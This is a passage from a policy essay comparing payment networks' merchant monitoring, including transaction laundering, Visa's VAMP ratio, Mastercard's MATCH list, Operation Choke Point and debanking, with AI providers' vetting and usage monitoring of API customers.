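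Most of the surviving booters added Bitcoin, and a few turned to Google Wallet or other virtual currencies. Yet many kept opening PayPal accounts, even after losing the money in earlier ones. One went through 22 accounts after the reports began. Karami, Park and McCoy took this persistence as a sign that the alternatives brought in fewer customers, and it is probably the study's best evidence that the pressure hurt the booters' business.

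PayPal resembled a model provider more than an acquirer does, because it opened the accounts itself and could close them without asking another company. Its experience suggests that closing accounts can do real harm to a business that needs ordinary customers, but only while someone keeps finding the new accounts. When the researchers' software became good at finding them, some booters stopped displaying their payment details and made customers request them manually.

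### Three large banks and the shops that came back

Brand owners expanded their complaints over the next few years. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, which represents them, said that since 2012 it had helped shut more than 4,900 merchant accounts that took payments for 200,000 websites, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). That is about 40 websites per account, which explains why brand owners preferred closing accounts to closing websites. The coalition's count leaves out the accounts that sellers opened to replace the closed ones.

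McCoy, whom luxury brands had hired to trace payments, was also buying counterfeits. Michigan Public (2016) reported that 97% of more than 300 purchases with Visa cards were traced to the Bank of China, the Bank of Communications or the Agricultural Bank of China. The brands complained to Visa, Visa complained to the banks, and the banks closed the accounts. The shops then reappeared, often at the same web address and with the same bank.

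In 2012, a seller that drew a complaint usually had to find another bank, but these sellers often did not have to, even though three banks should have been an ideal bottleneck by the reasoning of the 2011 study. An internal Visa document listed fines of $5,000 to $200,000, which are small sums for some of the largest banks in the world. Visa could have expelled the banks, but probably few people expected it to. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that both networks almost never cut off a bank for handling fraudulent payments, and that merchants may treat the fines passed on to them as a cost of doing business.

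So having few banks in the chain helps only if the card network is willing to lose one of them. A small bank in Latvia or Azerbaijan had much more reason to worry about being cut off than the Bank of China did.

By this time, specialist firms had emerged to protect the sellers. McCoy (2016), in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, called them "rogue payment facilitators". They arranged card processing for shops selling counterfeits and tried to block test purchases while letting real orders through. They did this with anti-fraud software, which merchants normally use to reject stolen cards, and with blacklists of suspected investigators that they shared with one another.

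For a 2018 paper on the trade, Hongwei Tian, McCoy and two colleagues again sent secret shoppers to counterfeit sites and traced the accounts that received the money. The firms they found knew how to set up shell companies and open merchant accounts in those companies' names, according to APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, which announced an award for the paper. "Anything you try - they adapt to," McCoy said. He still thought payments were the best place to attack, because a new shell company with a bank account is far more trouble to set up than a new website.

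### How a hidden business gets paid

A counterfeiter can use a shell company's merchant account only if the acquirer doesn't know who is really selling. In transaction laundering, a hidden business passes its payments through an approved merchant's account. Thomson Reuters' *The growing threat of transaction laundering* also calls this "factoring" and "unauthorized aggregation". Relays do much the same with access to AI models.

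The simplest way for a merchant to hide is to use a front shop. Someone registers a company, builds a website that offers phone cases, and passes the acquirer's checks. An illegal pharmacy then processes its card payments through the phone-case shop's account. The shop may never sell a phone case, and whoever set it up may run several more so that losing one account doesn't stop the pharmacy.

A real business can also lend its account in return for a share of the money. This is harder to spot because the business has genuine customers and a history. In their 2012 study, McCoy and colleagues found a counterfeit software programme taking payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. They did not say whether the agency had agreed. Criminals sometimes use a stolen password to take over an honest merchant's account and change the bank details, as Mastercard's *Building digital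 trust by combating scams and fraudulent merchants* (2025) describes, and the merchant may not find out until later.

The hidden seller may instead join a payment facilitator or a similar service that collects money for many businesses. Between August and October 2011, two drug programmes took card payments through an online wallet company that resembled PayPal. To the acquirer, the payments appeared to be the wallet company's. Mastercard requires each payment to carry an ID for the individual shop, which solves part of this problem, but the facilitator still has to know who the shop really is.

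Some processors have a financial reason not to look too closely at their merchants. In 2012 an ordinary shop might have paid less than 2% of its sales for card processing, while a high-risk merchant might have paid a middleman 10% or more. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, says small processors often accepted more chargebacks than usual in return for much higher fees.

### What sign-up checks miss

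When the phone-case shop applies for an account, the acquirer sees a registered company, a working website and an owner with a clean record, all of which may be genuine. The deception begins later, when the pharmacy's payments start going through the shop's account. Nobody told the acquirer about the pharmacy's website, so checking the owner's passport more carefully would not have revealed it.

The number of new businesses makes this worse. According to Mastercard's 2025 paper, so many open each month that fraudulent ones get past the early checks, and they have often disappeared with the money by the time anyone uncovers them. The paper also suggests that some payment companies lack the incentive to catch them.

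A test purchase gives the clearest evidence. An investigator orders from the pharmacy and checks which merchant and acquirer appear on the card record. If the record shows the phone-case shop, the acquirer has a direct link between the shop and the pharmacy. A purchase costs a few tens of dollars, but the investigator must already know about the pharmacy, and the seller must accept the order. McCoy and colleagues found shops that refused any card whose first six digits matched an issuer they distrusted, so the researchers needed cards from several issuers. They also needed fresh names, addresses, phone numbers and internet connections.

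Website scans are cheaper to repeat. Software can visit every approved site each week and look for pills on the phone-case shop's pages, or for products that don't fit the category code. But a careful launderer will keep such evidence off the front shop's site, so the scan will find nothing.

The payments themselves may still look suspicious. If a phone-case shop has an average sale of $140 and customers who reorder every month, the acquirer should call the shop, although it might just sell expensive cases to businesses that order regularly. PayPal could also sometimes see which site a buyer had come from, until some booters began sending buyers through an intermediate website first. The acquirer can't prove laundering from patterns like these, but it can use them to decide where a test purchase is worth the money.

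Launderers can defeat this kind of analysis by spreading their sales across many shops. A criminal group that researchers named BogusBazaar ran more than 20,000 fake shops and took payments through PayPal, Stripe and ordinary card processors, according to PaymentsJournal. It escaped detection for years partly because each shop handled so little money. The shops were themselves the fraud, not a front for another business, but low volumes would protect a launderer in the same way.

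### Cases against payment companies

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) telemarketing rule forbids credit card laundering. It also forbids giving substantial help to a deceptive telemarketer while knowing about the deception or deliberately avoiding finding out. This standard is more lenient than the card networks' own, under which an acquirer can owe a fine however careful it has been.

In August 2017 the FTC began proceedings against payment companies involved in a telemarketing scam called Money Now Funding. One was a sales organisation, which signs up merchants for acquirers. The Paypers, a payments news site, saw the case as a sign that regulators had started to notice transaction laundering after years of concentrating on criminals who moved cash. In 2018 Andrew Smith, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Congress about the agency's actions against processors (Smith,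 2018, *The Federal Trade Commission's Enforcement of Operation Chokepoint-Related Businesses*).

In 2025 Paddle.com, which handles payments for software sellers, agreed to pay $5 million to settle FTC accusations that it had helped deceptive tech-support schemes, The Green Sheet reported. The Green Sheet described the case as one of a growing number against payment firms that had ignored warning signs or had weak controls. A settlement is not a finding of guilt, and the $5 million is weak evidence of how much such schemes took from buyers.

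Payment records can also be more useful than closing the account. The Los Angeles Times described lawyers who obtained records of a Shanghai account through a New York court and used them to find a network that had shipped counterfeit blood glucose test kits to 600 American pharmacies. Closing the account on the first complaint would have stopped one stream of payments but might have left the network in place. Such records were already getting harder to obtain in 2015 because Chinese banks were becoming stricter about secrecy.

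Nobody knows how large the whole problem is. In May 2025 Mastercard quoted an estimate from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai that scams had cost people more than $1.03 trillion worldwide in 2024. A year later it quoted a figure of $442 billion from the alliance's 2025 report. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, and both cover every kind of scam, including many that involve no merchant. Feedzai sells fraud detection and Mastercard sells scam detection, so all three organisations benefit if the problem looks large. The FTC counted just over $12 billion in losses in the United States in 2024, but it included only losses that people reported.

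### Mastercard's rules for 2026

Until recently, Mastercard encouraged monitoring mostly by reducing its BRAM fines for illegal sales when an acquirer had hired an approved monitoring firm. This gave acquirers a good reason to buy the service but less reason to care how well it worked, because the discount didn't depend on whether the firm found anything.

In 2026 Mastercard made more of this work compulsory. Acquirers must scan every new merchant's website and check for signs of transaction laundering before the merchant takes its first payment, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*. The rules began to apply in January and took full effect on 24 July. G2 Risk Solutions, which sells the monitoring, adds in *MMP Requirements 2026* that acquirers have 15 days to fix any problems the monitoring finds.

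Mastercard announced the other main change in Hyman (2026), *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts*. Acquirers and payment facilitators must actively monitor their merchants and start an investigation within 72 hours when signs of a scam reach a set level. If they confirm the scam, they must stop the merchant from accepting Mastercard. Many acquirers already watched for the same signs but could respond at their own pace. The consultant Ken Musante told Payments Dive that they now need evidence that they responded. Visa still leaves acquirers more discretion over how to respond and relies on fees and fines.

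The payment company Checkout.com sets out some of the triggers in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?*. They include stricter ones for new merchants, meaning those with less than six months of Mastercard sales and more than 500 transactions a month. An investigation must begin if, for example:

- refunds and chargebacks together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days, or
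- two different issuers each report at least one payment that a buyer was manipulated into making.

A sharp fall in the share of payments that issuers approve, or an alert from Mastercard, can also trigger an investigation. Yaremchuk (2026), in *Mastercard's revised scam merchant monitoring*, also lists alerts from approved monitoring firms as a trigger, and says the programme covers all merchants worldwide that take card payments without the card present.

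In 2011 the evidence against a merchant came mainly from brand owners, who had to find the shop, buy from it and complain. Many of the new triggers depend on buyers and their banks, who learn of a scam without looking for it. That should make the system faster against shops that cheat their customers. It will do much less about a pharmacy whose customers get the pills they wanted, since they have no reason to complain. The main chance to catch that pharmacy is the scan before it opens, when a front shop is likely to look most legitimate. Model providers would struggle to copy the faster detection of scams, because they have no equivalent of the buyer's bank.

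A new shop with 1,000 sales in a month would reach the 5% trigger with its fifty-first refund or chargeback. An honest shop could reach it after one late shipment, especially if it refunded people promptly. The Paypers warns that fast growth and shipping delays can look like a scam. The trigger leads to an investigation, not immediate closure, so much depends on how carefully an acquirer investigates when it must start within three days and risks a fine.

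Mastercard has also given issuers a tool that scores merchants for risk while a payment is awaiting approval. In a pilot with one issuer, it detected about 80% of the merchants that the issuer itself had identified as risky, many of them as early as 90 days before the issuer first flagged them. But Mastercard did not say how many honest merchants the tool flagged, and without that number the 80% is hard to judge. If 1,000 of 100,000 merchants were scams, the tool would catch 800 of them at that rate. If it also flagged 2% of the honest merchants, that would add 1,980 more, and most of the flagged merchants would be honest.

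The 500-transaction threshold spares acquirers from investigating a tiny shop over two or three refunds. But a group that copied BogusBazaar could apparently put 400 sales a month through each of 20,000 shops, or 8 million in total, without any shop meeting the definition of a new merchant.

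## Stricter limits and merchants wrongly cut off, 2013 to 2026

Mastercard's 2026 rules require acquirers to investigate particular merchants. Visa relies more on a single number for each acquirer, the monthly share of its payments that led to a fraud report or a dispute. Visa charges the acquirer a fee if that share is too high. The acquirer can choose how to reduce it, and the cheapest way may be to drop a merchant that has broken no rule.

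Merchants also lose the ability to take card payments because officials or campaigners object to what they sell. Since 2025, however, the US government has told banks to stop refusing lawful businesses.

### How Visa counts fraud and disputes

The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP) began in 2025. According to Digital Transactions, it merged five older programmes, which had 38 different procedures for fixing problems. It covers payments made without the card present, mostly online. Visa gives this formula:

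VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

All three are monthly counts, so a disputed $5 download counts as much as a disputed $5,000 holiday. An issuer files a fraud report when a cardholder denies making a payment, and it opens a dispute to get the money back. If it does both for the same payment, that payment counts twice.

Visa added this double count on 15 May 2025, about two weeks before the new limits took effect, and raised the limits and cut the fees to compensate. Digital Transactions warned that the change could still seriously hurt businesses whose chargebacks mostly involved claims of fraud. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* describes the fraud part of the ratio as "undisputed fraud", which would rule out double counting, but Visa's published formula has no such exception. The formula had not changed by late October 2026, when *The fraud report is a third ledger*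 (Berryman, 2026) set it out again.

These are the limits in Asia-Pacific, Canada, Europe and the United States:

| Who exceeds the limit | Ratio in basis points | Minimum reports and disputes a month | Fee for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 50 to just under 70 | 1,500 | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 70 or more | 1,500 | $8 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 150 or more (220 before April 2026) | 1,500 | $8 |

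The merchant limit in Latin America was 150 from the start. In central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it stays at 220, according to Visa's document, with a lower minimum of 150 reports and disputes worth at least $75,000. PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) lists the fees. Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* adds that Visa charges nothing for a first breach in any twelve months.

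A merchant at exactly 150 basis points needs 100,000 Visa transactions a month to reach the minimum of 1,500 reports and disputes. A shop with 10,000 transactions and 200 reports and disputes has a worse ratio, 200 basis points, but too few reports and disputes for Visa's merchant limit to apply. Those 200 still count against the shop's acquirer, so the acquirer may drop the shop even though Visa would not have acted against it.

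Careful merchants can also end up with a bad ratio. Many use 3-D Secure, in which the issuer checks the buyer's identity during the purchase, for example with a code sent to a phone. If the payment later proves fraudulent, the issuer usually bears the loss and cannot open a fraud dispute. But it must still report the fraud to Visa, and Berryman points out that this report counts toward the merchant's ratio. So 3-D Secure helps the ratio only when it prevents the fraud.

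Some fraud reports are false because the cardholder made the purchase and then denied it. Merchants could not contest a report if the issuer never opened a dispute. Visa changed this on 18 April 2026, according to *April 2026 Compelling Evidence 3.0 Update* (Matthews, 2026), published by Chargebacks911, which sells help with disputes. A merchant can now have such a report left out of its ratio by showing two purchases, between 120 and 365 days old, that the same cardholder did not dispute. Both must match the reported purchase on at least two details, one of which must be the buyer's device or internet address.

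This won't help with first-time buyers, and a shop that opened less than four months ago can't use it because none of its sales are old enough. In April 2026, Visa also introduced a fee for payments that qualify through 3-D Secure.

### Why an acquirer drops a merchant that is within its limit

Suppose an acquirer settles 10 million online Visa payments in a month and they draw 51,000 fraud reports and disputes. Its ratio is 51 basis points, just over the acquirer limit of 50. One of its merchants accounts for 250,000 of those payments and 3,000 of the reports and disputes. That merchant's ratio is 120 basis points, which is within the merchant limit of 150. If the acquirer drops the merchant, it has 48,000 reports and disputes on 9.75 million payments, and its ratio falls to 49.2 basis points, back within its limit.

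At 50 basis points, an acquirer with 10 million payments reaches the limit at 50,000 reports, so this one is 1,000 over. The same rate on the merchant's 250,000 payments is 1,250 reports, and the merchant has 3,000, an excess of 1,750. The acquirer can get back under the limit by dropping any one merchant with an excess above 1,000. A merchant with the same 120 basis points but only 100,000 payments has an excess of 700, so dropping it would not be enough.

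The fees make this worse for the merchant. Visa applies its merchant limit only while the acquirer is within its own limits. According to PayPal, once the acquirer goes over, the fees apply to every merchant with a ratio of 50 basis points or more. This merchant's 3,000 reports would then cost $12,000 a month at $4 each, but they would have cost nothing if the acquirer's other merchants had had slightly lower ratios.

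If the acquirer earns five cents on each payment, the merchant brings in $12,500 a month, just enough to cover the merchant's fees. But suppose the acquirer's other merchants above 50 basis points have 20,000 reports between them, which adds $80,000 in fees. By dropping the one merchant, the acquirer gives up $12,500 and avoids $92,000 in fees that it would otherwise pay itself or pass on to merchants that might then leave.

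None of this prevents any fraud. The merchant takes its customers, and its 3,000 reports, to another acquirer.

The acquirer has better options if it has time. It could help the merchant cut its reports by about a third, which would bring the acquirer just under 50 basis points. Visa charges nothing for a first breach, which allows some time for this. The acquirer could also sign up safer merchants, since just over 200,000 extra payments with no reports would have the same effect. A large acquirer that serves a supermarket can do this easily, but a small one that specialises in risky trades probably can't.

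A model provider would face the same incentive if a law judged it by the share of its requests reported as abuse. A firm that tests computer networks for weaknesses, with their owners' permission, could stay well within the rules and still push the provider over its limit.

### What Visa reported after a few months

Visa thinks the programme is working. In *What's possible when the payments ecosystem moves together on security*, Visa's chief risk officer, Fabara (2026), reported that nearly half of the acquirers Visa had identified improved within one quarter. The ratio among identified acquirers fell by 45%. Those that fixed their problems also had more payments approved, which added about $1.5 billion in payment volume.

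Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because Visa identifies acquirers when their numbers are unusually bad, and such numbers tend to be followed by better ones. Fabara also lists "intentional movement away from persistently high-risk traffic" among the causes. This could mean that acquirers stopped serving criminals or that they dropped merchants like the one at 120 basis points, and Visa did not separate the two.

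The ratio for the whole system is better evidence, because moving a merchant from one acquirer to another doesn't change it. Fabara estimated that this ratio fell by more than 10% in a quarter, saving issuers over $30 million. So at least part of the improvement didn't come from moving merchants between acquirers.

But a lower ratio doesn't always mean less fraud or fewer unhappy buyers. Visa doesn't count disputes that merchants settle early through approved tools, some of which Visa sells. One of them, Rapid Dispute Resolution, automatically refunds buyers under rules that the merchant sets in advance. Buyers benefit from getting their money back sooner, but a merchant can lower its ratio this way without changing what it sells or how it sells it.

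### Mastercard's shared list of dropped merchants

A merchant that loses its account can apply to another acquirer, but acquirers must check a shared list that may include the merchant's name. The list is called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants), and Mastercard has renamed the current version MATCH Pro.

Acquirers write the entries. Mastercard also lets approved payment facilitators and processors use the system, though the acquirer remains responsible for accuracy. When either the acquirer or the merchant ends their contract, the acquirer must add the merchant within five calendar days if it has reason to believe that one of Mastercard's listed grounds applies. These grounds include laundering, too many chargebacks, too much fraud, a fraud conviction, bankruptcy, illegal sales and poor protection of card data.

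The threshold for chargebacks is much lower than Visa's minimum of 1,500 reports. A merchant meets Mastercard's long-standing test if its chargebacks in a single month exceed 1% of its Mastercard sales and total at least $5,000. A furniture maker with 300 sales could meet it with four chargebacks of $1,500 each after a delivery company lost a shipment. If the furniture maker's acquirer then closed the account, the acquirer would have to add the business to the list.

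The merchant dropped for a Visa ratio of 120 basis points might not meet that test, because Visa's ratio includes fraud reports as well as disputes. If its Mastercard chargeback rate were 0.6% and no other reason applied, the acquirer would have no grounds to list it.

An entry can also affect an owner's other businesses. Acquirers can record up to five owners of each merchant, and Mastercard searches the last five years of entries for matching names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and tax numbers. It also looks for names that sound alike or differ by a likely typing error, such as "Rogers" and "Rokers". For up to a year after a merchant passes the check, Mastercard can alert the acquirer that ran it if another acquirer lists the merchant.

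These searches make it harder for a dishonest owner to start again under a new company name, but they can produce false matches. Mastercard requires the acquirer to confirm that an entry concerns the right merchant. It also warns that someone listed for identity theft may be the victim, because a criminal may have used that person's details to open an account.

The list is formally a warning, and Mastercard states twice in its rules that an acquirer may accept a merchant on it. But an acquirer that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a small shop has little reason to spend hours investigating an old entry, so for many listed merchants the list probably works like a ban.

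A merchant that wants to contest an entry must go to the acquirer that made it. The merchant needs to provide only its name and address, the owner's name, and its website if it has one, and it doesn't need a lawyer. The acquirer must reply within 30 days, answer questions about the entry within seven days, and tell the merchant which reason it gave for the entry. Mastercard can ask to see the reply. The Green Sheet reports that an entry stays for five years and that removal is rare. Acquirers typically remove a merchant only if they added it by mistake or if it has since fixed the problems with how it protects card data.

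The merchant is therefore asking a bank to admit its own error. Mastercard can penalise an acquirer for leaving out a merchant that belongs on the list, or for entering wrong information and failing to correct it within a reasonable time. An unsure acquirer therefore risks more by leaving a merchant off than by adding it and correcting the entry later. Mastercard does forbid acquirers from threatening to list merchants in order to collect money over minor matters.

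### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that moved money for fraudulent merchants. Most of the payments were direct debits from bank accounts, not card payments, but the idea was familiar from the campaigns against spam.

The department sent more than 50 subpoenas. It relied on a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting a federally insured bank, and argued that a bank could be "affected" by fraud it had itself facilitated. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina settled for $1.2 million. Prosecutors said the bank had let a Texas processor move about $2.4 billion, including payments for internet payday lenders, in return for about $850,000 in fees. Two more banks settled in 2015, CommerceWest for $4.9 million and Plaza for $1.225 million.

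Four Oaks earned less than four cents on every $100 it moved. At margins that low, answering a subpoena could cost a bank more than it would ever earn from the customer.

Critics said that lawful businesses were losing their accounts too. Their best evidence was the FDIC's 2011 list of about 30 "high-risk" kinds of merchant, which put sellers of firearms, coins, fireworks and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes. Republican staff on the House oversight committee argued in 2014 that the department was using the operation to shut down legal trades, especially payday lending. Payday lenders sued the bank regulators that year.

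The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014 and said people had misunderstood it. In 2015 its inspector general found that the agency had played little part in the operation and had not used the list to target banks. But the inspector general also found that the list had led some bank executives to think the FDIC wanted them to avoid those merchants.

That seems the most plausible explanation of what went wrong. Banks can leave a trade that no regulator has forbidden, because a bank that sees its customer's trade on a regulator's list of risks can close the account without being fined. In January 2015 the FDIC told banks to judge customers one by one instead of refusing whole categories, and it required its examiners to put in writing any recommendation to close an account.

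The Justice Department announced in August 2017 that the operation was over and called it misguided. The FDIC settled the payday lenders' lawsuit in 2019 without paying them anything. Neither side produced a reliable count of the lawful businesses that had lost accounts. The three settlements suggest that some banks had ignored signs of fraud, but three cases can't justify the effect on unrelated trades.

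### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the pressure came from Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group that opposes the sexual exploitation of women and girls. It published an open letter to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies, saying it had found hundreds of games depicting rape, incest and child abuse on two online game shops, Steam and itch.io. The group said it had complained to Steam first and been ignored.

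Within days Valve, the company that runs Steam, removed hundreds of adult games. It also added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. On 24 July Itch.io, a much smaller shop used mainly by independent developers, announced that it had hidden all its adult content from search and browsing while it checked what the payment companies would accept. According to press reports, this affected more than 20,000 pages. Itch.io said it had acted too quickly to warn the developers because it feared losing the ability to take payments at all.

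Most of those pages had nothing to do with the complaint. They included romances, educational material and games about the developers' own lives. About a week later, itch.io began showing free adult games again because they needed no payment company. Meanwhile, it looked for firms willing to handle the paid ones.

The companies then publicly disagreed about who had made the decision. Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had instead spoken to the processors and their acquiring banks. According to Valve, the processors rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing Mastercard's rule against illegal or brand-damaging transactions.

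Both accounts can be true, because Mastercard did not need to order Valve to act. An acquirer that fears a fine under that rule will ask its processor about anything that looks doubtful, and the processor will ask the shop. Itch.io reported a similar answer from its payment processor, Stripe, which said its banking partners would not let it support sexually explicit content, even though the card networks generally allowed such content with the right controls.

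Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with its own rule, which covers lawful images that Mastercard, in its sole judgement, considers "patently offensive" and lacking serious artistic value. An acquirer can't know in advance how Mastercard will judge a particular game, and neither can the developer, who has no contract with either company. Visa said it required extra safeguards from banks that served merchants with a higher risk of illegal sales, and that it did not make moral judgements about legal purchases.

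Collective Shout also had a reasonable case. Some of the games showed sexual violence in ways that may have been illegal in some of the countries where Steam sold them, and Steam, which had millions of customers, had not answered the group's complaints. But payment companies were poorly placed to settle the dispute. They could threaten to stop all of a shop's sales over a small part of its catalogue, so itch.io had to protect the whole business first and review individual games afterwards.

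Mastercard also charges some of these trades more. PayPal reports that in 2026 Mastercard introduced charges of two cents plus 10 basis points on each sale by "specialty" merchants, in addition to $1,000 a year for registration. The category includes adult content, cryptocurrency and online gambling, though Mastercard exempted gambling and pharmacies in the EU from the new charges. A site that sells 1,000 adult videos a year at $20 each would owe $1,040, or 5.2% of its sales, while one that sells 100,000 would owe $5,000, or 0.25%. If acquirers pass these charges on, a small seller may have to leave the business even if nobody has ever complained about that seller.

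### The order on fair banking

On 7 August 2025, a few weeks after the games disappeared, President Trump signed an order called *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It referred to Operation Choke Point and told federal bank regulators to stop banks from refusing customers because of their political or religious beliefs. It also covered lawful businesses that a bank disfavoured for political reasons.

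The order gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. Reputation risk is the danger that a customer's bad name will damage the bank. Regulators had treated it as a reason to examine a bank's choice of customers, and critics said it let officials object to any trade they disliked. The order also required regulators to look for banks that had refused customers on these grounds and to take action against them, including fines.

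Bank trade groups welcomed the order. They said banks want to serve as many customers as they safely can, and that pressure from regulators had forced them to close accounts. This explanation is convenient for the banks, but Operation Choke Point suggests it is at least partly right.

The OCC reviewed the nine largest banks it oversees. In December 2025 it published preliminary findings that all nine had restricted some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023 by refusing them or requiring extra approval. The industries included oil and gas, coal, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco, adult entertainment and cryptocurrency.

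The OCC issued a further report in October 2026. Compliance Week's *OCC report on 'debanking' at nine largest US banks* (2026) said the OCC had found that the banks used reputation risk policies to deny services over customers' lawful activities and their social, political and religious views. Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* described many instances in which banks had "disadvantaged" customers over their ideological views.

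Banking experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) thought the OCC's report was politically motivated and said that reputation risk was real. They have a point about the risk, because a bank loses money if depositors or business partners leave over one of its customers. But a bank should be able to estimate that loss, and both banks and regulators could cite "reputation" without doing so.

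In August 2026 two federal bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they could look, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to act against discriminatory account closures. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questioned whether the bureau has the legal authority to do so and noted that the bureau had also promised to avoid "novel legal theories".

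The order helps only some of the merchants who lose card payments, because Visa and Mastercard are not banks and the OCC reviewed banks' policies, not the networks' rules. The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would go further and forbid card networks from cutting off lawful businesses over political or reputational concerns.

The order would not help the merchant at 120 basis points either, because its acquirer dropped it over its ratio, not politics. An acquirer that dislikes a lawful trade could also cite a merchant's ratio, often truthfully. Adult sites, for example, have long had a reputation for disputes from buyers who deny purchases to avoid explaining them at home. A regulator would then have to find out whether the acquirer had kept other merchants with the same ratio.

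### How many closures are mistakes?

No public data show what share of closed merchant accounts were closed by mistake, how many merchants acquirers have dropped because of VAMP, how many names are on MATCH, or how many merchants have asked for removal and succeeded. Visa's report on its first results has figures for acquirers, issuers and payment volume but none for merchants who lost their accounts.

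People mean different things by "mistake." The furniture maker with the lost shipment exceeded Mastercard's limit, so its acquirer followed the rules in listing it, but most people would still say the system had treated an honest business as a bad one. The merchant at 120 basis points broke no rule, yet its acquirer made no error about the facts. A count of acquirers' factual errors would leave out both cases.

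Closing an account also removes the evidence of whether the decision was right. An acquirer that keeps a doubtful merchant soon learns this from later chargebacks, so its records contain many examples of merchants it should have dropped sooner and few of merchants it should have kept.

Mastercard could help show how often merchants are wrongly listed by publishing figures on removal requests, since it has the right to see how acquirers reply to them. The figures would be only a rough guide to the error rate. Suppose acquirers listed 10,000 merchants in a year, 500 of them asked for removal and 100 succeeded. That is 20% of those who asked but 1% of those listed. The real error rate would probably be above 1%, since some honest merchants give up or never learn why banks keep refusing them. It could also be well below 20%, since merchants with a good case are more likely to ask.

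## From reviewing each AI application to proposing checks on cloud customers, 2020 to 2025

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 language models through an API, and it checked developers much as an acquirer checks merchants. A developer had to apply twice, first to join a private trial and again before offering a finished application to the public. Within three years OpenAI had dropped both steps. By then, others were proposing checks modelled on banking law, but mostly for customers who rent computing power rather than those who use a finished model.

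### Approval before launch

OpenAI (2020) called the second step a production review. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Tools that wrote unlimited text on any subject were difficult cases because OpenAI considered them especially open to misuse. Developers could make them safer by having a person check the output, restricting who could use them, or limiting them to one topic. OpenAI also said it would cut off applications with too few safeguards against misuse by end users, so a developer could lose access without intending harm.

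An acquirer asks a new merchant what it sells and who owns it. OpenAI's published questions covered what the application did, but not who owned the company behind it. Although they were well suited to catching carelessly designed products, a dishonest developer could describe a harmless application, pass the review and then use the access for something else, much as an illegal pharmacy takes payments through a phone-case shop's merchant account.

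In November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting at once, although OpenAI still reviewed applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). Tens of thousands of developers were already using the API. OpenAI also prohibited some content, including adult content, because its systems could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Banks had refused whole industries for a similar reason, and in both cases honest customers lost out because nobody could easily tell them apart from the others.

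### What OpenAI learned about misuse

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. The misuse it found was much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act where it had no clear policy.

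OpenAI had capped the length of the model's answers because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long, misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, OpenAI found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and it came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater risk.

This suggests that any review before launch is limited, because a reviewer can ask only about dangers that somebody has already thought of. But OpenAI did not report how many of the hundreds had passed a review, how many customers it had cut off by mistake, or how much misuse it had missed. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

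The review ended soon afterwards. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. Two weeks later OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications at all and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. According to the company's explanation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI believed that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers".

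Monitoring can catch a developer who lied on the form, so OpenAI had a good reason for the change. But OpenAI gave up the information that acquirers probably find most useful, the customer's stated line of business. Suppose a customer registers a flashcard app and then requests 50,000 messages telling people to pay a fee for a waiting parcel. The mismatch is suspicious even before anyone judges the messages. Without a registered purpose, the provider has to guess it from the requests, and a courier company might send similar messages.

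OpenAI has since brought back its approval requirement for any service that gives other people direct access to its models, effective 20 November 2026. Applications that only use a model to power their own features do not need approval.

### Looking for unusual customers

OpenAI's switch to monitoring resembled a proposal that Javadi and colleagues had made in 2020. They knew that a provider could vet each application, and that some did, but they were interested in services that anyone could start using with a few clicks. Their main example was face recognition. They suggested five patterns that might deserve a closer look, though each could also have an innocent explanation:

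| Pattern in a customer's requests | What it might indicate | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very frequent requests to detect faces | Surveillance of a population | A photo-storage company is sorting its users' holiday pictures |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of a population | A photographer covers football matches |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | A picture agency is cataloguing its archive |
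| Repeated attempts to identify the same person | Tracking of an individual | A newspaper is indexing pictures of a politician |
| Objects on a watch list, such as placards | A controversial use, such as screening protests | A museum is labelling a collection of protest photographs |

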